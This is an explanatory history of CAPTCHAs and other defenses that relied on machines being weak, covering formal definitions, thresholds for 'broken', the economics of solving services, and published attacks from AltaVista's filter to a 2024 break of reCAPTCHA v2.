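# CAPTCHAs, spam filters and other defenses that relied on machines being weak

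## What a capability-gap defense is and when it counts as broken

In the early 2000s, anyone who wanted a free Yahoo email account had to type a distorted word shown in a picture. Yahoo added this step because bots, which are programs that use a website automatically while posing as people, were signing up for thousands of accounts every minute. People could read the distorted letters, but the programs of the time mostly couldn't. An automated test like this, meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, is called a CAPTCHA (Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart).

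Yahoo's picture is also a capability-gap defense, a safeguard that works only while the attacker's machines cannot do something that legitimate users, or the defender, can do. Early spam filters that looked for telltale phrases were another, and so was the advice to recognize a fraudulent letter by its bad spelling. A safe with a random six-digit combination that jams after three wrong tries does not depend on such a gap. Unless attackers drill it open, they have three chances in a million, however clever they are. Better software doesn't improve those odds, but Yahoo's picture got weaker every time somebody improved text recognition.

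### Two kinds of error

A false negative is a bot that gets through, and a false positive is a legitimate user whom the site turns away. Any site can eliminate false negatives by making the letters illegible, but then nobody can sign up. The difficulty is keeping bots out while letting nearly everyone else in.

The words "nearly everyone" matter because even a small failure rate affects many people when a site issues millions of challenges. *How Good are Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs?* (Bursztein, Bethard and colleagues, 2010) reports a week of figures from eBay for November 2009. Users answered about 98.5% of nearly 14 million challenges correctly, which left over 200,000 failures in a week on one website, though some may have been by bots, since the count does not separate them from people. Other tests were much harder for people. When three paid workers saw the same image, all three gave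 the same answer only 71% of the time on average. False positives also fall more heavily on some groups. For audio challenges, which sites offer to people who cannot see the picture, all three workers agreed only 31% of the time. Non-native speakers of English were slower overall, and less accurate on tests that used English words.

A bot that fails can also try again with almost no effort, while a person who fails a few times may give up and leave.

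### The formal definition

Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003), who coined the name CAPTCHA, also tried to define it precisely in *CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security*. They noted that nobody can prove that programs must fail a test people pass, because the human brain, viewed as a mechanism, is a program that passes it. They therefore borrowed an approach from cryptography. Cryptographers usually show that anyone who broke a code could also solve a problem that experts don't know how to solve, such as factoring very large numbers, rather than prove that the code is unbreakable. Von Ahn and colleagues applied the same reasoning to CAPTCHAs, using an unsolved problem in artificial intelligence.

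Their definition has three parts:

- A test is (α, β)-human executable if at least a fraction α of people pass it with probability greater than β.
- An AI problem is (δ, τ)-hard if no current program, working within time τ, answers at least a fraction δ of its instances correctly, and AI researchers agree that such a program is hard to find.
- An (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA is a test that is (α, β)-human executable and comes with a recipe that turns any program passing it more often than η into a (δ, τ) solution of some hard AI problem.

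The recipe is trivial for a picture of one warped word, since a program that passes the test is a program that reads words warped in that way. It takes more work for a test called MATCHA, where the visitor sees two pictures and must judge whether the second is a distorted copy of the first. Someone with a program that passes MATCHA can look for the original of any distorted picture by running the program against every picture in the collection and choosing at random among those it marks as a match. Von Ahn and colleagues prove that this finds the right one with probability at least η / (1 + 2N(1 − η)), where N is the number of pictures and η is the program's success rate on the test. With a thousand pictures and a program that passes 99% of the time, this lower bound is about 4.7%, against 0.1% for a blind guess among equally likely pictures. Passing the test therefore guarantees some skill,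 but the guaranteed success rate falls quickly as the collection grows.

They also insisted that designers publish the code and hide only the random choices behind each challenge. A test that depends on a secret stock of questions doesn't qualify, because an attacker who obtained them could pass without any advance in AI.

The definition gives defenders no setting they can raise to make a CAPTCHA much harder for programs but only slightly harder for people. In cryptography, someone who worries that attackers can factor 1,024-bit numbers can move to 2,048 bits, with modest extra computation for honest users. The nearest equivalent for a CAPTCHA is repetition. A program that passes 10% of the time passes twice in a row only 1% of the time, and von Ahn and colleagues show that repetition can widen any gap between people and programs, however small, as far as one likes. But a person who passes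 90% of the time passes twice in a row only 81% of the time. Allowing a few mistakes over many rounds fixes this, but the number of rounds in their general bound then grows with 1/(β − η)², where β − η is the gap between the success rates of people and programs. If that gap shrinks from 80 percentage points to 10, the bound rises 64-fold, and people have to complete the extra rounds.

### Who wins in the "win-win"

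Von Ahn and colleagues called CAPTCHAs a win-win situation, because either the test holds and websites can tell people from programs, or somebody breaks it and solves a useful AI problem.

In the second case, AI research and whoever wrote the program benefit, but the website that relied on the defense loses. The argument combines gains that go to different parties.

The paper gives two reasons a CAPTCHA can still protect a website. A CAPTCHA only has to hold for the minute or so it takes someone to answer it, so a program written next year cannot undo this year's protection the way it could expose an old encrypted letter. The site can also switch to a different hard problem. The second reason holds only while unsolved problems remain, and according to the same paper, many AI researchers expect all of them to be solved eventually.

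An early attack went as the inventors of CAPTCHAs had hoped. Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik at Berkeley wrote a program that passed Yahoo's test about 80% of the time, and claimed that their method was significant progress in reading text generally. Many later attacks did not go that way. In *Gotta CAPTCHA ’Em All*, a survey of twenty years of these tests, Guerar, Verderame and colleagues (2021) point out that some attackers exploited flaws in the design of a particular test instead of solving the underlying AI problem. Such attacks defeat the website's defense but contribute little or nothing to AI research.

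### Three thresholds for "broken"

The strictest widely used standard for when a CAPTCHA counts as broken comes from Microsoft Research. In *Building Segmentation Based Human-Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)* ("human interaction proof" is another name for a CAPTCHA), Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues (2005) wrote that the human success rate should approach 90%, while automatic scripts should succeed no more than once in 10,000 tries (0.01%). They argued that a test that people pass 90% of the time and programs pass 1% of the time may well not be good enough, because a program loses so little by failing.

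By that standard, Yahoo's test was broken even against a program that did no image processing. The test drew its words from a list of about 561, so guessing one at random would succeed 0.18% of the time, about eighteen times the limit.

Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell (2011), in *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses*, thought 0.01% "too ambitious" for just this reason, that random guesses can succeed. They called a test broken once a program gets at least 1% of its answers right, on a set of at least 1,000 challenges it has not seen before. The percentage covers only the challenges that the program chooses to answer, since a careful attacker skips the ones that look hard. Blind guessing at Yahoo's word list does not count as a break on this rule. (Thirteen of the fifteen tests they attacked did fall.)

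A third threshold is parity, the point where programs pass as often as people do. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) cites a 2023 study of 1,400 participants that reported near 100% accuracy for software on distorted text and 50% to 84% for people. The 0.01% and 1% rules differ from parity because they concern whether an attacker can use a program that still does much worse than a person. Past parity, the defense has no gap to rely on, and distorting the letters further is likely to shut out more people than bots.

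These thresholds are far apart. In 2005, Chellapilla and colleagues used a deliberately simple program to pass Google's test 4.89% of the time. At that rate, the test counts as broken under either of the first two thresholds, but the program is still far below parity.

### Breaking, exploiting, withdrawing

Even with a fixed threshold, "broken" can mean that a researcher has published an attack, that criminals have made money from one, or that the site has taken the test down. These events may be years apart.

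A published attack may have little effect. In December 2009 a program by Jonathan Wilkins that solved reCAPTCHA, a CAPTCHA service used by many large sites, became publicly known. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, tested it and measured solve rates of 30% on challenges from early 2008 and 18% on those from late 2009, far above either numerical threshold. By late January 2010 reCAPTCHA had changed its design, and Wilkins's program had not been updated to match.

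Xrumer, a commercial program for posting spam on web forums, cost $540 and came with solvers for the weaker tests that common forum software used. When Motoyama and colleagues tried these solvers, nearly all of them were right every time. Krebs on Security (2010), in a report on a business that solved CAPTCHAs for paying customers, called the tests "little more than a speed bump" for people who mass-produce fake accounts.

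Withdrawal can come very late. In a companion paper, *Designing Human Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPS)*, Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues (2005) judged most deployed tests already vulnerable and found most companies reluctant to make them harder for fear of putting off users. By Rijo's account, Google shut down the first version of reCAPTCHA only in April 2018, more than eight years after Wilkins's program appeared, though the design had changed in between. How long any of these defenses lasted therefore depends heavily on which event is counted as its end.

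### When an attack pays

The thresholds matter in practice because the solve rate helps determine whether an attack is profitable. An attack is profitable when the solve rate (p) times the value of each success (v) is greater than the cost of each attempt (c), or p × v > c. Equivalently, the attacker's average cost per success, c / p, must be less than v.

If an attempt costs $0.00001 and the program passes 1% of the time, each success costs $0.001. Hiring a person to do it costs the same.

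A solving service sells CAPTCHA solutions produced by paid people, software or both. When people do the solving, the customer's bot sends the challenge image to the service, a worker types the answer, and the bot submits it. Motoyama and colleagues bought solutions from eight services and signed up as workers at two. The services commonly charged $2 per thousand solutions, though prices went as low as $1 and one service charged $20. Workers typically earned between $0.50 and $1 per thousand. The median response time was 14 seconds, and at all but one of the services 86% to 89% of answers were right.

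The price has hardly changed since. Boing Boing's *Virtual sweatshops versus CAPTCHAs* (2012) reported that one service charged $0.70 to $1 per thousand, and Rijo found 2026 prices of $0.50 to $1 for ordinary image challenges.

A CAPTCHA has to be passable by people, so an attacker can always hire people to solve it, and however cleverly the image is designed, a success never has to cost much more than a tenth of a cent. When a hired person reads the letters, the test has correctly identified a human, but for the website the result is still a false negative. Chellapilla and colleagues derived their 0.01% limit on a program's success rate from the cost of hiring people. At $0.001 per human solution, a program that passes once in 10,000 tries matches the cost of hired labor only if each try costs a ten-millionth of a dollar.

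Motoyama and colleagues thought CAPTCHAs were still useful because they impose a cost on spammers, even if it is small. They used an earlier estimate that one spam message earned about $0.00001, a single data point that they said to treat with caution. At that rate, a spammer who pays $0.001 to open an email account has to send about 100 messages to recover the cost. If the provider closes the account sooner, the spammer loses money despite having passed every test. A CAPTCHA that is adequate for an obscure blog can therefore be useless for protecting something valuable.

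The researchers were even more optimistic about defending against software solvers. In most security arms races, the defender has the harder job of recognizing new variants that the attacker produces, but with CAPTCHAs the website produces the variants and the attacker has to recognize them. Low solve rates also make attackers easier to detect. Many forums blocked a network address after five to seven failures, and an attentive site can detect a program from a shift in the overall pass rate. Suppose a solver costs $10,000 to write and passes 30% of the time. To be cheaper than human labor at $0.50 per thousand CAPTCHAs solved, it needs 20 million successes, or over 65 million attempts, before the site changes its design. The owner of one solving service told the researchers that he had tried software and that it was "a big waste of time."

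That calculation was right for 2010, but it assumed that the attacker had to buy a new solver for every new design, which is no longer true. The web page for the 2011 study by Bursztein and colleagues now opens with a warning that generalized techniques have made the study's attacks and design advice obsolete. An attacker whose solver carries over from one design to the next can spread its $10,000 cost across all of them.

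## Distorted-text CAPTCHAs, 1997 to 2014

AltaVista, a search engine of the 1990s, let anyone submit a web address for it to index. Some people wrote programs that submitted large numbers of addresses, and certain addresses many times over, to push them up the rankings. In 1997 Andrei Broder and his colleagues developed a filter against this, which Baird and Popat (2002), in *Human Interactive Proofs and Document Image Analysis*, describe. It chose letters at random, set each in a random typeface, then rotated and resized each one, so that the result looked like a ransom note. In January 2002 Broder told Baird and Popat that the filter had been in use for "over a year" and had cut spam submissions by "over 95%". (That is the operator's own figure, with no count of the people it turned away.)

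The filter's designers assumed that attackers had nothing better than ordinary optical character recognition (OCR) software, which was built for clean, high-quality scans. Other designers assumed the same. PayPal printed widely spaced random letters and digits under a grid of dashed lines. In September 2000 Udi Manber, Yahoo's chief scientist, asked Manuel Blum's group at Carnegie Mellon University for a way to keep advertising bots out of chat rooms. The group wanted a test that would resist attack "for many years" and came up with Gimpy, which showed about ten English words, some repeated, in overlapping pairs. Visitors had to type any three. Yahoo used a simpler version, EZ-Gimpy, with a single word on a cluttered background.

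Baird worked on a test called PessimalPrint, which imitated bad printing and photocopying. He and his colleagues tried it on ten graduate students and three commercial OCR programs, and found a range of settings at which the students could always read the word and the programs never could. But the test drew on only 70 words, so a program that guessed without analyzing the image would be right 1.4% of the time, which is enough to break the test under either of the numerical thresholds described earlier.

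Baird and Popat thought that the gap between human and machine vision was wide and closing only slowly, because few if any systems in the history of OCR had combined high accuracy, full automation and versatility. This was a reasonable forecast about reading machines in general, but it was much less reassuring about attackers, who need automation but not high accuracy or versatility. A solver that is right one time in a hundred may be accurate enough, and a solver for Yahoo's test only has to read Yahoo's test.

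### Reading whole words from a short list

Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik, the Berkeley researchers who attacked Yahoo's test, could generate as many practice images as they wanted because Blum's group had published the code that made them. In *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* (2003), they report generating 200 EZ-Gimpy images, using 9 to tune their programs and testing on the other 191.

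Their method uses a description that they call a shape context. The program picks a point on the edge of a letter and records roughly how far away, and in which directions, the rest of the edge lies. It does this for points in the picture and on clean model letters, then looks for matching descriptions. Clutter spoils some of the descriptions, but usually enough remain accurate to find a match.

They wrote two programs on this basis. The first marked between 5 and 30 places where a letter seemed likely, linked neighboring ones into strings, and discarded every word on Yahoo's list of 561 whose three-letter sequences did not all turn up. It then scored the few remaining words, and named the right one in 158 of the 191 images (83%). The second program compared whole words with the picture and was right in 176 (92%).

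Gimpy was harder, because its words overlapped so heavily that even a person often can't identify a letter cut out of the image. But the beginnings and ends of words tended to stay visible. Gimpy's 411-word dictionary contained 128 different opening pairs of letters and 112 closing pairs, so a good guess at either left only about 20 candidates. After guessing one word of an overlapping pair, the program erased the edges that matched it and looked for the other word in what remained. It found three correct words in eight of the 24 images (33%). With so few images, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 18% to 53%. Even an 18% success rate would defeat the test because, as Mori and Malik point out in *Breaking a Visual CAPTCHA*, a bot can send thousands of requests.

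*Up to the Challenge*, a November 2002 article in SIAM News, reports the reactions of Blum and Manber, who had started the work on CAPTCHAs. Blum was delighted, particularly because the method was general. Manber said that it was nice from an academic point of view, but "with my Yahoo hat on, there's more work to be done."

Both programs depended on the short list of words. Without it, a program could not tell whether a smudge was an "e" or a "c", or recover a word from its first two letters. In August 2004 Yahoo introduced a new test that used random letters and digits instead of words. A program now had to locate every character and then read it.

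### Cutting and naming

Segmentation divides the image into pieces containing one character each, in the right order, and recognition identifies the character in each piece. People probably do both at once without noticing, but for programs of the early 2000s they were separate tasks, one much harder than the other.

*Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)* (2004), by Kumar Chellapilla and Patrice Simard at Microsoft Research, describes attacks on six schemes and measures separately how well they found the characters and how well they identified them. For each scheme, Chellapilla and Simard used 2,500 hand-labeled images. They wrote simple custom code to find the characters, then trained a convolutional neural network, a program that learns visual patterns from examples, to identify them. They used no word lists, even where a scheme had one, because they wanted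 a method that would work on all six.

| Scheme | Segmentation correct | Each character named correctly | Average length | Whole image solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailblocks | 88.8% | 95.9% | 7 | 66.2% |
| Register.com | 95.4% | 87.1% | 5 | 47.8% |
| Yahoo, version 2 | 58.4% | 95.2% | 5 | 45.7% |
| Yahoo, EZ-Gimpy | 56.2% | 90.3% | 4.8 | 34.4% |
| Ticketmaster | 16.6% | 82.3% | 6.23 | 4.9% |
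| Google | 10.2% | 89.3% | 6.5 | 4.89% |

The last column multiplies the segmentation rate by the recognition rate raised to the power of the length. This assumes that mistakes on different characters are independent, which they may not be. All six results are hundreds of times higher than the 0.01% that Chellapilla and Simard took as the limit for a sound test.

A program that recognizes single characters with 95% accuracy would read six already separated characters correctly about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). On Google's scheme, the network recognized single letters with 89.3% accuracy, which would have solved about 48% of the images if the letters had been perfectly separated. The attack actually solved 4.89%, so the need to separate the letters, called segmentation, cut the solve rate nearly tenfold. Chellapilla and Simard described the attack's segmentation method as very simple and expected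 to improve on it.

To stop programs at the recognition step by distorting each letter more, a designer would need letters that almost everyone can read and that a trained network gets wrong about four times in five. Microsoft's standard was for people to pass 90% of the time and programs 0.01%. With six separated characters, people must then read each one correctly at least 98.3% of the time (0.983⁶ ≈ 0.90), and programs no more than 21.5% of the time (0.215⁶ ≈ 0.0001).

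In *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition*, Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues (2005) looked for distorted characters that people could read better than computers and found none. In each of seven experiments, they increased one kind of distortion or clutter in steps from mild to extreme. Forty-four employees of a large software company typed what they saw, one character per box. A neural network did the same task after training on 90,000 characters with the same kind of distortion or clutter.

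The network matched or beat the people in all seven experiments:

- With small ripples along the strokes ("local warp"), people did very well at the two lower settings and poorly at the two higher ones. The network stayed above 99.5% through the third setting and still named over 96% correctly at the fourth.
- With thin lines across the letter, people's accuracy fell quickly once the lines grew dense, while the network stayed above 95% throughout.
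- With thick lines across the letter, both collapsed, the people further than the network, since the lines simply covered up the letter.
- Bending the whole letter ("global warp") cost both sides a little accuracy, and the network kept a slight lead.
- Thick lines beside the letter, and thin cuts through it, hardly troubled either side. Thick cuts troubled people slightly once they grew dense.

The program had trained on 90,000 examples and the people had not, but the comparison is still relevant because an attacker can collect examples and train on them, while a website can't ask its visitors to do the same. The volunteers were also mostly well educated, with normal or corrected vision and an average age of about 34, so the general public would probably have done worse. The result is very bad for CAPTCHA designers because, where more distortion made a large difference, it reduced people's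 accuracy before it reduced the program's.

That left segmentation, the step of locating each character, which Chellapilla and Simard said was hard for programs for several reasons. A program has to try its recognizer at many positions in the image, and most of them contain only half a letter, the end of one letter and the start of the next, or a stray line. Nobody can collect training examples of all these non-letters, so the recognizer keeps reporting characters that aren't there. If it reports 20 candidates and 8 are real, there are 125,970 ways to pick 8 of them. Chellapilla and Simard therefore proposed images full of curved strokes that could pass for pieces of letters, and Microsoft put a similar design on the registration page of its Hotmail email service.

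### The defense moves to segmentation

Microsoft's scheme was probably the most carefully engineered text CAPTCHA of its time. Specialists in machine learning, document processing, security and usability had worked on it for years, and Microsoft had filed three patent applications. In the summer of 2007, Jeff Yan and Ahmad Salah El Ahmad at Newcastle University collected and studied 100 of its images, then wrote a program to separate the characters. *A Low-cost Attack on a Microsoft CAPTCHA* (2008) reports that the program fully separated the characters in more than 90% of 500 new images, taking about 80 milliseconds per image on an ordinary desktop computer.

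The program used simple image processing. It turned the image black and white, repaired hairline cracks in the letters, sliced the image wherever a column of pixels was empty, and grouped touching pixels into objects. It then had to tell letters from stray arcs, which was easier because the designers had tried to keep the text readable for people. In the 2005 experiments, thick arcs had hardly bothered people as long as they did not cross the letters. The deployed scheme kept thick arcs off the letters, although a thin arc sometimes connected the two, so the program could usually treat a thick arc as a separate object. Arcs also tended to be small and near the border of the image, and unlike A, B or 8 they never contained a closed loop.

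Yan and El Ahmad estimated that a complete solver would pass about 60% of the time (90% times 0.95⁸, for the scheme's eight characters). That estimate would have to be thousands of times too high for the scheme to meet its design goal of 0.01%. They told Microsoft in September 2007 and, at its request, kept the attack confidential until April 2008. In February 2008, there were reports of a surge of spam from Microsoft's email accounts, and a security firm analyzed a bot that was opening accounts with a success rate of 30% to 35%. The bot sent each image to a remote server, and it was unclear whether software or hired people supplied the answer.

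An earlier attack by Yan and El Ahmad shows that distorting letters may give little protection. They solved several schemes that had defeated the best OCR software on the market, succeeding almost 100% of the time, by separating the characters and counting the pixels in each one. The distortion changed how a letter looked, but evidently left its pixel count distinctive enough to identify it.

Guerar and colleagues list many of the ways designers tried to make CAPTCHAs difficult for machines again, including three-dimensional letters, letters visible only while they moved, and a scheme from the file-sharing site Megaupload in which characters overlapped and parts of them disappeared where they met. The most widely adopted method was to push the letters together until they touched or overlapped, which typographers would call negative kerning. The resulting images had no empty columns between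 letters and no stray arcs to remove, which made Yan and El Ahmad's tricks much less effective.

In a 2011 study, Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell broke thirteen of fifteen deployed schemes. Their tool, Decaptcha, removed background noise, split the text into characters and identified each one. It solved 66% of the images from the payment company Authorize.net and 43% of those from eBay, but none from reCAPTCHA or Google's own scheme.

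### reCAPTCHA and its labels

*A History of Human Interaction Proofs* (ramimac.me, 2023) recounts that reCAPTCHA came out of Carnegie Mellon in 2007, after Luis von Ahn, one of the inventors of the CAPTCHA, realized how many hours people were wasting on CAPTCHAs, about ten seconds at a time. He decided to put that effort to use by showing visitors two words from scanned documents, at first old editions of the *New York Times*. Google bought the company in 2009 and used the system on Google Books. In 2012 it added pictures of street names and addresses from Google Maps.

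Guerar and colleagues explain that the system had a stored answer for one of the two words, while OCR programs had failed to read the other. Visitors were not supposed to know which was which. Anyone whose answer matched the stored one passed, and the system treated their reading of the other word as correct too.

AltaVista had to guess what would confuse OCR software, whereas reCAPTCHA used words that OCR software had already failed to read. This protected websites less than one might think. Visitors only had to type the known word correctly, so an attacker's program could get the unreadable word wrong every time and still pass. And a word that defeats a general OCR program may not defeat a neural network trained on reCAPTCHA images, as Chellapilla and Simard had shown for other schemes.

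Each reCAPTCHA answer also paired a picture of a hard word with a person's reading of it. Programs learn to read from such pairs, which researchers call labeled data. Chellapilla and Simard had to label their thousands of images by hand, and later attackers paid people to do it, whereas reCAPTCHA collected labels as a by-product of its ordinary operation. The use that these histories describe is digitization, in which people's answers filled in words that OCR had missed. The test may also have partly trained the machines that later beat it, but the digitization work doesn't show how much the answers improved recognition software, and whether any improvement reached attacks on CAPTCHAs is more speculative.

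### Solving without cutting first

Until about 2013 attackers worked on one scheme at a time, which was the defenders' remaining advantage. *The End is Nigh* (Bursztein, Aigrain and colleagues, 2014) describes how a researcher would find a flaw in the way a scheme hid its letters, the website would repair it or change the design, and the search would begin again. One group broke the 2011 version of reCAPTCHA with an elaborate procedure that didn't work on other schemes with similar distortions. Another group needed nine consecutive steps to read letters drawn only in outline.

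Bursztein and colleagues, a team from Google and Stanford, removed the separate step of cutting the text into letters, so their program doesn't have to find where a letter ends before identifying it. The program uses bends in the upper and lower outlines of the text to mark every possible cut, and nearly all of these many cuts are wrong. It takes every piece between two cuts that is neither too narrow nor too wide to be a character, compares it with characters it has learned, and scores the match. Each possible sequence of pieces then adds support to an answer in proportion to its scores, and the program chooses the answer with the most support.

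Chellapilla and Simard had sketched a very similar method in 2004, in which a recognizer tried every position and a calculation picked the most probable combination, but they had no results for it. One obstacle was the amount of computation required. An early version of the 2014 program could take up to nine hours on one twelve-letter image, though the team later made it much faster.

The program solved every scheme they tried, without any adjustment from one to the next:

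| Scheme | Solve rate |
|---|---|
| Baidu, 2013 version | 55.22% |
| eBay | 51.39% |
| CNN | 51.09% |
| Baidu, 2011 version | 38.68% |
| Wikipedia | 28.29% |
| reCAPTCHA, 2011 version | 22.67% |
| reCAPTCHA, 2013 version | 22.34% |
| Yahoo | 5.33% |

(The paper's abstract has 33.34% for reCAPTCHA, which doesn't match either figure in its introduction. All three are far above the 1% that the team required.)

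Some of these schemes also drew lines through the text. After several failed attempts to remove the lines, the team taught the program to treat "piece of a line" as one more character. On Baidu's 2011 scheme, this raised the solve rate from 8.78% to 17.27% before any further training. In that training, people looked at the pieces the program had misread and told it whether the error came from how it had cut the text or how it had read the piece.

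Redesign had been the standard response to every earlier attack, but it did not work for Baidu or reCAPTCHA, which both changed their designs between 2011 and 2013. Baidu switched to hollow letters, and the automated solve rate rose by more than 16 percentage points. reCAPTCHA distorted its words more aggressively, and the rate fell by only a third of a percentage point.

The program was still unattractive to spammers in 2014. Bursztein and colleagues wrote that it was complex and would cost more to reproduce than hiring cheap labor to solve CAPTCHAs. But computation was getting cheaper while the price of labor was stable, and attacks also came to need less data. In 2017, Dileep George and colleagues presented a vision model that broke text CAPTCHAs after learning from relatively few examples.

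### What the distortion cost people

In 2005, Chellapilla and colleagues warned that the tests were getting harder for genuine users while attackers got better at breaking them. Later measurements on deployed tests fit the warning. In a 2010 study of more than 1,100 people by Bursztein, Bethard and colleagues, workers often disagreed about the same image. According to Searles and Tsudik's *Observing CAPTCHAS "in the Wild"* (2023), the study mainly found that tests were often harder, or slower to solve, than expected. People also gave up more often on slower tests.

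The human scores of 50% to 84% that Rijo cites come from Searles and Tsudik's own study and deserve some caution. For text, the researchers didn't know the right answers, so they showed each image to three people and counted how often at least two agreed. Agreement rose by 20% on average when they ignored capitalization, so a good part of the apparent human error was in choosing between capital and small letters. The 99.8% score for software comes from an earlier paper, not from a test on the same images. The difference in speed is harder to dismiss, since people needed between 9 and 15 seconds, while programs needed less than one in the published attacks that Searles and Tsudik cite.

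Some of the clutter tested in the 2005 experiments barely reduced people's accuracy. But the program could also read through that kind of clutter, or an attacker could later identify and delete it, as with the thick arcs in Microsoft's scheme. That left designers with measures that also stopped people, and by 2013 even some of those no longer stopped programs.

In 2013, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at Google reported that their network read the hardest class of reCAPTCHA images with 99.8% accuracy. By Guerar and colleagues' account, Google announced in 2014 that AI could solve even the most difficult distorted text at that rate, and moved to a test based on visitors' behavior. Spammers at the time probably couldn't match that figure, since Google could train on far more solved examples than an outsider could, and Bursztein and colleagues' general solver had managed only about 22%. Still,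 Google could hardly rely on distorted text to identify people when its own software could read the text almost perfectly. General AI models of 2026 can transcribe distorted text without a purpose-built solver.

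## Image grids, checkboxes and hidden risk scores, 2007 to 2024

Some designers stopped asking visitors to read distorted text and asked them what a picture showed, because recognizing objects in photographs looked much harder for a program. A program that reads distorted text only has to learn a few dozen shapes, but a cat can be black or ginger, curled up or half hidden behind a sofa. Small children easily recognize a cat in all these forms, but the programs of 2007 were bad at it.

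### Cats and dogs

Microsoft's Asirra (Elson, Douceur et al., 2007) showed visitors twelve photographs of cats and dogs and asked them to pick out the cats. People passed 99.6% of the time, in under 30 seconds. A similar earlier test, KittenAuth, had fewer than 100 pictures, so an attacker could label them all by hand. Asirra had three million, from Petfinder, a website that finds homes for homeless animals. In return, Microsoft put an "adopt me" link under each photograph.

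Because Asirra relied on a secret stock of labeled pictures, it was not strictly a CAPTCHA by von Ahn and colleagues' definition.

Each photograph has two possible answers, so a blind guess gets all twelve right once in 2¹² = 4,096 tries, or 0.024% of the time. That is above the 0.01% limit that other Microsoft researchers had set for a sound test. Elson and colleagues expected computers to pass no more than once in 54,000 tries, barring a major advance in machine vision. Blind guessing does better than that, so their estimate presumably includes the effect of some extra safeguard around the test.

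The test lasted about a year before someone published an attack. Golle (2008), in *Machine Learning Attacks Against the Asirra CAPTCHA*, used 13,000 labeled photographs and an ordinary PC to build a program that tells cats from dogs by color and texture. It was right about 82.7% of single photographs. To pass, it had to be right twelve times in a row:

0.827¹² ≈ 0.102

A program that is right 83% of the time on each photograph would solve about 10% of the challenges (Golle gives 10.3%, presumably from a less rounded accuracy), some 420 times the rate of blind guessing. The designers had estimated that machine vision would solve 0.2%, which corresponds to about 60% accuracy on each photograph. Raising that accuracy from 60% to 83% therefore multiplied the solve rate by about fifty.

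Adding photographs would have helped for a while. If mistakes are independent, the human pass rate of 99.6% implies about one error in 3,000 photographs. With 49 photographs, Golle's program would have passed the test 0.01% of the time and people about 98% of the time, though people might have needed two minutes. But a program with 99% accuracy on single photographs would pass that longer test 61% of the time.

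Golle thought Asirra could still work. He recommended dropping a feature that gave partial credit for nearly correct answers and keeping one that limited attempts. Hugging Face, a site that hosts material for machine learning, now offers photographs from Asirra as a data set.

### The checkbox and the grid behind it

Google's second version of reCAPTCHA, which Shet (2014) announced in *Are you a robot?*, also used photographs, but only for some visitors. In most cases, the visitor only had to tick a box labeled "I'm not a robot". Advanced Risk Analysis, a system Google had built in 2013, analyzed how the visitor behaved before, during and after the test. If it couldn't classify the visitor as a person or a bot, the visitor had to solve a puzzle.

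Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis (2016), in *I Am Robot*, worked out the steps by experiment:

1. When the visitor clicks the box, the browser sends Google the address of the page, the results of several checks on the browser itself, and any Google cookie. (A cookie is a small file that lets a website recognize a returning browser.)
2. Google's system estimates how likely the visitor is to be honest.
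3. If the estimate is high, a tick appears in the box. If it is low, the visitor has to solve a puzzle.
4. After a pass, Google validates a short-lived token, and the website checks that token with Google before it opens the account or posts the comment.

The cookie made this possible because it could connect a visitor to earlier activity on Google's services even when the visitor had not logged in. Few other companies had comparable data.

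The usual puzzle in 2016 showed a sample picture above a grid of nine small pictures, and the visitor had to choose the ones that matched. Shet pointed out that on a phone, tapping pictures of cats or turkeys is much easier than typing distorted text. In one week around the launch, more than 60% of reCAPTCHA traffic on WordPress and more than 80% on the games shop Humble Bundle was given the version without a puzzle. Four years later, Google said about half of users passed with a single click.

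Sivakorn and colleagues found that Google still showed distorted text to some visitors, and that the hardest images went to those who had solved many challenges or whose browsers had failed certain checks. Because software could already read these images, the researchers suspected that Google was using them to slow down paid workers at CAPTCHA-solving services.

### The 2016 attack

A bot now had two ways through. It could solve the grid, or it could look respectable enough never to see one.

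Sivakorn and colleagues found that Google's system gave the easy checkbox to any browser with a Google cookie more than a week old, even if nobody had used that cookie to browse. An attacker could therefore make cookies in bulk and wait. The researchers created over 63,000 in a day from one computer, and passed between 52,000 and 60,000 checkboxes a day from a single network address. A new Google account counted against a visitor for 60 days, even if it had been verified by phone.

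For the grid, the researchers used services and free programs that attach keywords to photographs, such as "wine" and "glass". Their program then compared the keywords with the subject of the puzzle. In a live test against Google, it solved 70.78% of 2,235 challenges, taking about 19 seconds each. In a similar test at Facebook, it solved 83.5% of 200. Facebook's pictures were sharper, and its wrong answers were unrelated to the right ones, whereas Google might show nine pictures of food and ask the user to pick out the soup.

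Some of the program's success came from weaknesses in Google's design. Pictures often repeated, and ten kinds of content accounted for over 91% of the challenges. The grading was also lenient. In 74% of the grids, exactly two of the nine pictures were correct, and an answer with both of them and one wrong picture still passed. Three pictures chosen at random would include both correct ones in 7 of 84 combinations, or one time in twelve, so such a grid was several hundred times easier to pass by blind guessing than Asirra.

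The researchers also sent 700 of the challenges to a solving service that charged $2 per thousand. Its workers answered 321 of them acceptably (46%), and 88 timed out. A version of the researchers' program that used no online services, and so cost practically nothing to run, had a success rate of 41.57%. The workers might have improved with practice, but the price advantage that had protected text CAPTCHAs from software was nearly gone.

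After Sivakorn and colleagues reported all this, Google changed the risk analysis, withdrew the sample picture and ended the lenient grading. The researchers also tried drawing lines across the pictures, which cut their success rate to 16% or less on 100 challenges. They considered this a temporary measure, because attackers can learn to clean up pictures as they had learned to clean up text.

### What "100%" measured in 2024

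Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, reported that their program solved 100% of Google's image challenges, where earlier programs had solved 68% to 71%. They took YOLOv8, a publicly available program for recognizing objects, and trained it further on about 14,000 labeled pictures of the things that Google's grids contained, such as buses, bridges and hydrants. (General AI models can attempt the same grids without that extra training.)

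The trained program identified single pictures correctly 82.4% of the time. Golle's 2008 program had almost the same accuracy, but it only had to choose between two animals, while this one chose among thirteen categories.

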